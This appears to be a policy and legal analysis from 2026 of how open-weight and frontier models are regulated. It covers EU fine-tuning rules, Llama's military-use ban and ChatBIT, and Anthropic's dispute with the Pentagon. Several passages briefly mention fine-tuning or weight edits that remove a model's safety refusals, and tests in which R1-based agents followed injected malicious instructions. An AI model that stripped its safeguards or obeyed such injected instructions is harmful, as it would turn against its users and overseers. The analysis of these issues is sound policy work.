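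Quantisation involves little or no training, so the step that apparently restored the censorship in Perplexity's smaller model would count as almost nothing if measured by the amount of training. The same is true of some methods that edit the weights directly. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes work that removes the parameters most associated with R1's censorship while largely preserving the model's abilities.

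The European Commission's list of significant changes does not include political content, which the Commission was not trying to measure. By that list, a model that does mathematics as well as before and answers more freely about Taiwan has perhaps not changed much. The guidelines are harder to apply to a fine-tuner who removes the safety refusals from a very capable model. That could greatly increase systemic risk, which is on the list, at a tiny fraction of the threshold. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat such a fine-tuner as the provider, but few fine-tuners would expect it to.

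Its reasons for using compute are mostly practical. Providers can estimate compute fairly easily. A modification that large has probably changed the model in ways regulators and customers need to know about, and used enough new data to raise copyright questions. If the original model posed systemic risk, its developer could not reasonably have foreseen the effect of so much further training. The threshold is relative because training a large model on a given amount of text takes more compute than training a small one, so a fixed threshold would treat their modifiers unequally.

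The European Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold. It calls the test forward-looking and may change its approach as the technology develops. For now, the rule exempts nearly everyone who fine-tunes a large model. This spares thousands of small developers from paperwork over minor changes, and some would surely give up if they had to prove their changes were minor.

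In *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning* (2025), the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and the management scholar Matthias Holweg proposed keeping a compute threshold and adding a review of consequences. A modification that used little compute could then count if it introduced or amplified a risk, which would cover the removal of safety refusals. But someone would have to judge which consequences matter, and a small company may not be good at judging its own.

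A regulator could instead run the swap test on the weights, giving the old and new models the same prompts and comparing their answers to measure the change in behaviour. Arbabi and Kerschbaum's method could help. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on answers from DeepSeek's service, they could detect the shift after a single pass through the data. But their method only finds differences on subjects the auditor thinks to test, and it doesn't measure whether those differences are harmful. R1 1776, for example, would show a large change on China, which is what Perplexity intended.

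A modest duty to document deliberate changes to what a model refuses would have been easy to apply to Perplexity, which advertised its change. It would be less effective against a fine-tuner who quietly added censorship. Currently, DeepSeek is the provider of R1, and no one has a provider's duties for the difference between R1 and R1 1776. Perplexity can still be the provider of a search service that uses the model, with any duties that follow from that service's purpose. The guidelines are not binding and do not deal with liability, so they would not prevent a court from holding Perplexity liable for a false answer.

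### American companies that build on Chinese models

Most American companies that use Chinese models are not trying to change the models' politics. According to CAISI, downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms grew by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. Part of the appeal, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, is that a company can adapt an open-weight model and run it outside the developer's app while keeping control of its own data. Running the model elsewhere also avoids the filters on DeepSeek's website, but not any censorship in the weights.

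In the same announcement, CAISI warned that the models' censorship and weak security may pose a risk to application developers, consumers and US national security. In its simulated tests, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. An American company that builds an agent on R1 could take on that weakness along with the censorship.

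The US government could respond by refusing to buy anything built on a Chinese model. That would go further than OMB's guidance, which lets agencies buy any model that meets the two principles. Under a ban, nobody would have to find every hidden refusal first, and Rager and colleagues' results show how easily a developer can miss some. But a ban based on where the weights came from would presumably cover R1 1776 too, despite the fine-tuning meant to make it acceptable to Americans, since Perplexity changed DeepSeek's model and did not train a new one.

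Such a ban could also miss an American model that had learned from a Chinese one. Developers often distill a large model by training a smaller one on its answers. The smaller model doesn't always become censored. Naseh and colleagues found that DeepSeek's own distilled versions of R1, built on Qwen and Llama models, censored at most 0.3% of the study's prompts. But the Taiwan experiment needed only 30 censored answers, and a developer could overlook that many in a large training set.

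## Llama's licence and its use by rival militaries

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built an intelligence tool on Llama, a family of open-weight models from the American company Meta (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). Llama's terms forbade military use. Three days later, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama for national security work.

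### ChatBIT and the model underneath it

Six researchers from three institutions described ChatBIT, a military tool built on Llama, in a 2024 paper. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on about 100,000 military dialogue records so that it could process intelligence and answer questions for people making operational decisions. They hoped to extend it later to strategic planning, simulated training and command. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the researchers did not say whether it had entered service.

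Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, reports that in the researchers' tests ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another fine-tuned Llama, on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer. Those scores are weak evidence that ChatBIT would be useful to an army. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were very few compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most such models. If each record had 1,000 tokens, they would total 100 million, a ten-thousandth of the trillion that Cheung gives for the base model. So little data probably added little ability, but it could still have changed the model's behaviour a good deal, as a few censored answers did in the Taiwan experiment.

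It is unclear which version of Llama the researchers used. Reuters names Llama 2 13B but dates its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. Llama 2 launched that July (Fortune, 2023). Cheung also names Llama 2 but cites the paper that introduced the first Llama. The version matters because anyone could get Llama 2 by accepting a public licence, whereas Meta gave the first Llama only to researchers who applied for it, under a non-commercial licence that also barred military purposes. Somebody leaked the first Llama's weights online about a week later. If the academy's researchers used a leaked copy, they may never have agreed to any terms.

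Other Chinese institutions experimented with Llama. Cheung describes work at the state aircraft maker AVIC in which Llama 2 chose settings for jamming enemy radar, raising reward scores in a simulation by roughly 25 to 31%. Police researchers studied Llama-based models for summarising incident reports and predicting which calls needed officers first.

### What Meta forbade and whom it excused

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* begins, as the Llama 2 version did, with users promising not to use the model, "or allow others to use" it, for a list of purposes. One entry covers "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", along with activities subject to American arms export rules. It appears under a heading about activities that risk death or bodily harm, so an army might argue that it could still use Llama for administrative work such as scheduling dental appointments.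 Meta seems to read the ban more broadly, since the American uses it announced included Oracle's work on aircraft maintenance documents, which would hardly have needed an exception under the narrow reading.

In response to the Reuters report, Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, called any use of Llama by the PLA "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta also responded with a statement, quoted in Fortune (2024), that called the alleged role of one outdated American model "irrelevant" when China was investing more than $1 trillion in technology and Chinese companies were releasing their own open models. The two replies are compatible, but if Chinese researchers could easily have used another model, Meta's ban provided very little protection.

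Gizmodo reported that on 4 November Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced that Llama was available to US defence and national security agencies and to companies supporting their work. TechRadar's *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model* names Lockheed Martin among the partners. The same day, the American company Scale AI presented Defense Llama, a version of Llama 3 it had fine-tuned for military and intelligence planning. ChatBIT has much the same purpose. Meta also made exceptions for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union.

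Meta grants these exceptions separately from the Llama 3 policy. The policy on its developer site still forbids military use and does not mention the United States or its allies. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites government agencies and their partners to write in about prohibited uses and promises to consider each request individually. Lockheed Martin and the Academy of Military Science could therefore download identical files and give them the same prompts, but only Lockheed Martin would have Meta's permission.

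Llama 4's terms also treat users of the same weights differently depending on where they are based. A clause reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public collection of software licences, denies people and companies based in the EU rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. EU users may still use finished products that contain the models. According to Meta's FAQ, an American company may build such a product and sell it in Europe.

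### What other licences forbid

An acceptable use policy lists the content and uses that a developer prohibits. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that such policies are common across digital services and that enforcement is uneven. Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, put a similar list in the licence itself. A well-known one, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, accompanied the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. It forbids using the model for law enforcement purposes such as predicting that somebody will commit a crime, but it does not mention military use, so a tool like ChatBIT might comply with it. Llama's policy explicitly bans military use but has no general ban on police use.

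OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0, which, like the MIT licence, does not restrict how people use the software. Both licences mainly require anyone who passes the software on to keep the licence and copyright notices. Chinese developers have moved towards such terms. DeepSeek's earlier model licence prohibited military use in any form, but the company released R1 under MIT. Alibaba used Apache 2.0 for its Qwen3 models. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under a modified MIT licence that requires very large commercial services to display the model's name. A developer can choose new terms for each release, so K2's licence does not determine what users of the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro may do.

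Google made a similar change when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Its terms for Gemma 3 had included a prohibited use policy and a right to restrict use remotely, though that right would be hard to exercise on a computer Google doesn't control.

Meta now restricts some models more than others. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). The PLA could fine-tune Glimmer without breaching that licence. Fortune (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg published an essay the same day presenting American open models as an answer to Chinese ones. The larger Muse Spark Open followed in October. Its licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*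 (2026). Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta has withheld the weights of its stronger Muse Wonder, citing security and performance.

| Licence | Military use | Duties when passing the model on | Terms for large companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 licence and policy | Forbidden unless Meta agrees | Supply a copy of the licence and display "Built with Llama" | Separate licence if the company had over 700 million monthly users just before release |
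| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Not mentioned | Include the use restrictions in an enforceable agreement and notify the next user | None |
| Gemma 3 terms | Not mentioned | Include the use restrictions in an enforceable agreement and notify the next user | None |
| Apache 2.0 (Muse Glimmer, Gemma 4, Qwen3) | Not restricted | Keep the licence and notices | None |
| MIT (DeepSeek R1) | Not restricted | Keep the licence and notice | None |
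| Modified MIT (Kimi K2) | Not restricted | Keep the licence and notice | Display the model's name above a set number of users or level of revenue |

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) requires a company that fine-tunes Llama to supply the agreement with its new model, but not to make the recipient sign anything. OpenRAIL-M requires each distributor to impose the restrictions on the next user by contract. It also counts a model trained on the original's outputs as a derivative, so the restrictions are meant to cover distilled models too. Since Llama 3.1, by contrast, Meta has let developers train other models on Llama's outputs if they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. Meta accepts in its FAQ that such a model might not contain Llama at all, so the ban on military use probably does not apply to it.

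### Whether the terms bind anyone

A developer can base a restriction on copyright or on contract. Copyright is stronger because anyone who copies a protected work needs the owner's permission, even if they have never heard of the licence, whereas a contract binds only those who agreed to it. If copyright does not protect model weights, a developer has no infringement claim against a stranger who downloads a copy from someone else.

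The legal scholar Mark Lemley and the computer scientist and lawyer Peter Henderson argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that copyright probably does not protect a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. American copyright covers original expression by a human author, but an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors, and no person decides what any of them should be. The weights also serve a function, and copyright does not protect purely functional material. A developer could reply that its staff shaped the weights by choosing the training data, the design and the examples of good answers. But it is not clear that choosing the inputs to a process counts as writing its output. No court appears to have settled the question for a large language model.

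Even if copyright did protect weights, Meta might not be able to enforce a ban on military use through copyright law. American courts distinguish a condition on the permission to copy from a separate promise about conduct. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a federal appeals court held that players who used a bot in World of Warcraft broke their contract but did not infringe copyright, because the ban on bots had too little to do with the rights copyright gives an owner. An army could argue that a ban on military use is also just a promise about conduct. Meta could answer that running a model requires copying it into a computer's memory, and that the licence permits this only for users who follow the policy.

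To enforce the licence as a contract, Meta has to show that the user agreed to it. Llama 3.2's licence counts both clicking "I Accept" and "using or distributing" any part of the model as agreement. Suppose a university laboratory accepts the licence, fine-tunes Llama and posts the result on a file-sharing site without a copy of the agreement. An army engineer who downloads it there never clicks "I Accept" and may not know that the terms exist. American courts usually require some form of notice before they treat use as consent, so the engineer is probably not bound. The laboratory is in breach for leaving out the agreement, but suing it would not stop the army from using the model.

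Lemley and Henderson also point out that federal copyright law can override state contract law when a contract creates something like a private copyright, and some recent American decisions have applied this principle broadly. A court could therefore refuse to enforce restrictions on copying or using weights because Congress left the weights unprotected. Lemley and Henderson think that clauses against building competing models are most at risk, and that clauses against harmful use have a better chance of being enforced. When they wrote, they knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction, although users routinely broke such terms. They see some benefit in the lack of enforcement, since developers could use the terms to suppress research and competition. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to ban.

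### What Meta could do after a breach

Under Llama's licence, Meta can terminate the agreement with anyone who breaks it, and the user must then delete the model. Meta cannot check that this has happened. It confirms in its FAQ that it cannot see what people type into downloaded models or what the models produce, unless they share it. Reuters learned about ChatBIT because the researchers published a paper naming the model they had used. An army that kept its work secret would probably have gone unnoticed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, treats this loss of visibility as a risk in itself, because the developer can neither detect misuse nor trace it to a source.

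Damages would not help much either. Contract damages normally compensate for a loss. Meta gave the model away, so it did not lose a sale to the Academy of Military Science, and harm to American security is not Meta's own financial loss.

A developer can sometimes get copies removed without going to court. In March 2023, GitHub took down a tool for downloading the leaked first Llama after Meta sent a copyright notice. Such notices work because platforms usually prefer to comply, whether or not copyright protects the weights, but they have no effect on a copy that an army already holds. Gizmodo concluded that Meta had no recourse over ChatBIT, and RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, calls enforcing the military ban a challenge. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues from the case that regulators should worry more about who can technically get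 the weights than about what the licence permits.

Enforcement is harder still because the academy is in China. Llama's licence gives California's courts exclusive jurisdiction, and a court there might first have to decide whether the academy, as part of a foreign state, is immune from suit. If Meta won, it would need a Chinese court to enforce the judgment against China's army. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments, though Chinese courts have recognised a few American judgments.

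Chinese law offers some protection for models, at least between businesses. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, against a rival that had copied the structure and parameters of its model for turning faces into cartoons. The court relied on unfair competition law, not copyright. Meta would struggle to use that ruling against the academy because the two do not compete for customers.

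Governments can impose export controls without anybody's consent. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence for giving any foreign person access to two of Anthropic's hosted models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers because it could not verify each user's nationality. Meta could not have done that with Llama. American export rules also generally exclude software that is freely available to anyone. Khawam argues that controls can still help with open-weight models if they apply at the right chokepoints.

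### What a restriction costs under the AI Act

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not govern ChatBIT or Defense Llama. It still affects a developer's choice of licence, because Article 53(2) exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some duties, but not if the licence is too restrictive. Article 2(12) separately exempts open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, banned by the Act or, like chatbots, subject to transparency duties.

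Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the exemption frees a provider from preparing technical documentation for regulators, supplying information to companies that build the model into their systems and, if it is based outside the EU, appointing a representative there. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary, because publishing weights reveals little about either.

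To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider may not charge for any of this. The European Commission gives examples of terms that meet or fail these conditions.

| Term in the licence | Effect on the exemption | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credit the developer and keep its notices | Keeps it | Apache 2.0 |
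| Research or non-commercial use only | Loses it | The first Llama |
| Extra licence above a number of users | Loses it | Llama 3.2 |
| Free for some, payment for commercial use or large scale | Loses it | Probably Muse Spark Open |
| Proportionate limits on uses that pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights | Keeps it | A narrow ban on developing weapons |

Meta loses the exemption for the whole of Llama 3.2 because of a licence clause that affects very few companies. A business needs a separate licence if it had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the model's release. A start-up that reaches that size a year later does not need one.

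Llama's military ban might by itself fail the European Commission's test, which allows safety restrictions if they are proportionate and rest on objective criteria that do not unfairly target particular users. A ban on all military use, even for routine tasks such as scheduling an army's dental appointments, looks too broad. Meta's exceptions for the United States and its allies make the ban harder to defend as non-discriminatory, although Meta could argue that it assesses the risk of each use and not the user's nationality. A narrower clause against specific dangerous uses would be more likely to pass. OpenRAIL-M's list of restrictions would also need checking clause by clause, since the Commission's guidelines do not approve whole families of licences.

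The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a restrictive licence does not change whether the largest models qualify. Meta reported about 3.8 × 10^25 training operations for the biggest version of Llama 3.1, well above the 10^25 threshold, so that model could not qualify under any licence. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters for each token. By the approximation used above for R1, it would reach the threshold at about 40 trillion training tokens (10^25 ÷ (6 × 42 × 10^9)).

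For smaller models, the duties are mostly paperwork. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that neglect their duties up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta has until August 2027 to bring Llama 3.2, which it released in 2024, into compliance. A large company probably already has most of the required information. A small developer that wants to forbid commercial use faces a heavier burden, and might drop the restriction to keep the exemption.

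Companies that build on Llama benefit from its restrictive licence, because Meta owes them documentation that they could not demand for a smaller model under Apache 2.0. The European Commission justifies exempting such models on the grounds that open release already provides a good deal of transparency. This is true of the weights, but less true of the tests and known limitations that those companies would want to read about.

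### Whether the ban moves responsibility

Terms that a court might not enforce can still influence companies that care about their reputation. Lockheed Martin could have downloaded Llama as easily as the Academy of Military Science did, but Meta's announcement would have had little point if American contractors had been willing to ignore the policy. Large companies have lawyers who read licences, investors who ask about legal risks and contracts that require them to respect other firms' rights. Smaller developers often comply too. Bode's developers, who fine-tuned Llama 2, copied Meta's list into the *Bode Acceptable Use Policy* and asked their users to follow it.

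Hosting companies can help enforce the licence terms. Meta offers Muse Spark Open through services such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, which can close a customer's account. To run the model without such a service, a user needs two high-end desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them, a requirement that would deter many individuals but not an army.

A licence can also affect liability after something goes wrong. A company that accepted a ban on operating critical infrastructure and then used Llama to run a power grid would find it hard to argue that nobody had warned it. A court could treat the breach as evidence of carelessness even if Meta never sued. The ban could also count against Meta, because it shows Meta foresaw the use. An injured person's lawyer might ask why Meta relied on a written prohibition when it knew it could neither detect nor stop violations.

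Llama's licence makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether their use is appropriate, and requires them to cover claims that other people bring against Meta because of it. These clauses could shift the cost of a lawsuit from Meta to a solvent company that accepted the terms. They do not bind an injured person, who never agreed to them and can still sue Meta if the law allows it. The promise to cover claims may also not survive the end of the licence, because it appears in Section 5 and only Sections 3, 4 and 7 are listed as surviving termination. If Meta ended the agreement over a forbidden use, the user could dispute having to pay for claims that arose later.

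In ChatBIT's case, the ban mostly recorded Meta's disapproval. The academy's researchers chose the tool's purpose, gathered the records and did the fine-tuning, so they bear the main responsibility for it. The ban supports Meta's claim that it did not authorise them, but Meta can still be criticised for publishing a model that any army could adapt and that Meta could not recall. Meta's better defence is that the model made little difference, which depends on what alternatives the PLA had rather than on the licence.

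The American exception gives Meta more responsibility, at least morally, because Meta considered military work by the United States and its allies and approved it. If a contractor's Llama system contributed to a wrongful strike, Meta could not call that use unauthorised, as it did with ChatBIT. It would have to defend the permission it gave, even though it would know no more about the contractor's prompts than it knew about the PLA's.

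## Claude and the Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

Meta decided for itself when to let American defence agencies use Llama. Those agencies were already using Anthropic's model Claude when, in February 2026, the company refused to lift its ban on two military uses. The government responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The dispute began over a contract term and concerned whether a developer may refuse its own government a use that the law allows.

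### From a contract to a blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security work. In July the department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

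Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. The terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but these two bans were only contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter a model or shut it down after delivering it.

In autumn 2025 the department wanted Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply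 chain risk, a label normally applied to suppliers that might let an enemy tamper with military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

On 26 February, Amodei (2026) refused the Pentagon's demand in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He called the two threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

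The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that depended on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts.

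The government did not behave as if Claude were dangerous. On the morning the letter arrived, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". Fortune (2026) reported that the military was using Claude to help process intelligence and targeting data in the war with Iran. According to news reports cited in the court's order, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model, in April.

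### The case on each side

The government's best argument is about democratic control. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither chooses Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026) makes the point more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, arguing that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but an army cannot plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

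Vague contract terms can make this a practical problem. If an intelligence unit buys a large set of location records, somebody has to decide whether analysing them is "mass surveillance". Under Anthropic's terms, the department could be in breach even if its lawyers had approved the work. Michael also said that Anthropic had offered in December to consider exceptions if the department called for permission in real time, which would be an alarming arrangement during a war. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Before the department acted against the company, Amodei had told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

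Anthropic accepts that the military makes military decisions, but Amodei wrote that today's AI is not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved. He said such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence and offered joint research to make the AI more reliable, but the department did not accept the offer. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and a capable model can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

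The reliability argument is stronger than the surveillance argument. A developer has seen its model fail in ways a customer may not have, and Anthropic based its refusal on its own training and testing. The department could point to its own testing, but it cannot easily test for a failure it has not thought of. The surveillance argument is mostly about what the law ought to be, and the government's objection is strongest on that point.

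Still, refusing to supply a product is different from deciding what the government may do. Anthropic offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Hegseth said there were many others. But the government's complaint is stronger when a model is harder to replace, and the six-month phase-out suggests that replacing Claude was not easy.

### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The statute in that case, section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces, covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a national security system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that definition. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other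 "black box" model. Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which on 8 April refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed financial harm to one company against judicial management of military technology "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

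On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes both opinions. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch", but the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude by training each new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its views on regulation.

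Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that "manipulate" required deception or subversion, and that openly enforcing a restriction was neither. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing and becoming a security threat.

The majority is right that a developer keeps some influence over a customer who needs its next model. But a written restriction that both sides have read is very different from a hidden change to the weights, and the department tests each new version of Claude before using it. The majority's reasoning also seems to apply to any developer of a closed model, since each decides how to train its next model.

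On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, wrote on 20 November that the court probably would, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands and the one under section 3252 does not.

### What OpenAI accepted

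OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses that OpenAI rules out: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". Yet the contract allows the department to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI says it could accept this because it kept technical control.

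| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws", including through purchased data |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Where the model runs | On systems belonging to the department, its contractors or cloud providers | Only in the cloud, never on devices in the field |
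| Filters | A monitor that cannot intervene and whose scores Anthropic cannot see | Filters that OpenAI runs and can update |
| The supplier's view of use | None directly | Cleared OpenAI staff "in the loop" |

OpenAI added the surveillance wording on 2 March. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. The ban on using purchased data addresses one of Amodei's main concerns. However, because the wording includes "intentionally", it does not address Anthropic's warning that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

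The weapons clause is weaker than OpenAI's summary of it. It forbids independent direction of weapons only where another rule already requires human control, so the department can narrow the ban by changing its own policy. OpenAI denies this, saying the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. But the only dated policy in the published excerpt is Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, which is cited in a sentence about testing. The weapons clause cites "Department policy" without a date. Parts of the contract that OpenAI has not published may settle the point.

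Much therefore depends on the technical controls. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would have to carry its model on board, so a cloud-only service could not power one. That is a real obstacle, but a cloud model could still influence decisions made before anyone uses a weapon. OpenAI's filters might also catch uses that Anthropic could never have seen. OpenAI's prohibition is narrower than Anthropic's was, but OpenAI has some means of enforcing it, which Anthropic lacked.

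Because OpenAI runs the filters and has staff involved, it will find it harder to say afterwards that it knew nothing. It also has far more power to "deny" a model's function than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov, so the D.C. Circuit's reading of the 2018 law could apply more strongly to OpenAI if it had a dispute with the government. OpenAI told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation.

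Google reached a similar agreement in April. According to a Reuters report relayed by Fudan University, the classified agreement permits "any lawful government purpose" and states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control. It gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

### New targeting rules for the same model

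Directive 3000.09 is the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. Its central standard, as quoted by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve every use of force, but it does require testing, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before the department develops or fields them. The department can rewrite the directive without Congress because it is not a statute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the directive's definitions need updating because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

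In April 2026 the department reportedly changed a different document, its joint targeting doctrine, which governs how the armed services choose and approve targets. Amoussou (2026), in *Le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, attributes the news to internal documents seen by Bloomberg and says the revision opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, quotes the new wording, "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and concludes that it ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. That conclusion is too strong to rest on one phrase, because "actions" could include many steps that come long before any use of force. The directive also never guaranteed a human decision each time.

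The change matters because it can reverse what happens when nobody does anything. With a human "in the loop", the system proposes an action and waits, so an officer who falls behind creates a backlog. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a definition for weapons in which a human "on the loop" oversees a system that acts by itself unless the person overrides it. If such a system starts 120 actions an hour, one officer watching it has 30 seconds for each, and any the officer misses go ahead. Critics raised a related worry at a Washington hearing in September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

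The department could move from the first arrangement to the second without retraining the model, because it would change only the permissions and the approval step, which are part of the configuration p, and not the weights θ. A developer that had tested its model as an adviser might never learn that the model had begun to act. Whoever approved the doctrine and whoever configured the system to follow it would be responsible for the change.

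### Who answers for an unlawful strike

Suppose a general-purpose model summarises intelligence reports for a military headquarters and wrongly describes a civilian building as a military one. An officer accepts the summary without the checks the law of war requires, and a strike kills civilians.

The state is responsible first. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, which binds the United States, a state at war is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations. This applies no matter who built the software or whether the error came from the weights, the prompt or an outdated report.

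The commander may be personally responsible. American law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences but sets no explicit limits on where AI may help, according to CNN reporting carried by the Oregon television station KTVZ. Criminal guilt is harder to establish. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts accept recklessness, so an officer who reasonably relied on a well-tested system would probably not be guilty. An officer who skipped the checks despite knowing that the system often confused buildings might be. Commanders can also be guilty if they failed to prevent crimes by subordinates that they should have known about. Those subordinates include the staff who configured the model, but not the model itself.

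An unlawful strike can therefore put a state in breach of the law even when no individual is guilty of a crime. The victims would struggle to get compensation from an American court in any case. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for some wrongs, excludes claims that arise from combat in wartime and claims that arise in a foreign country.

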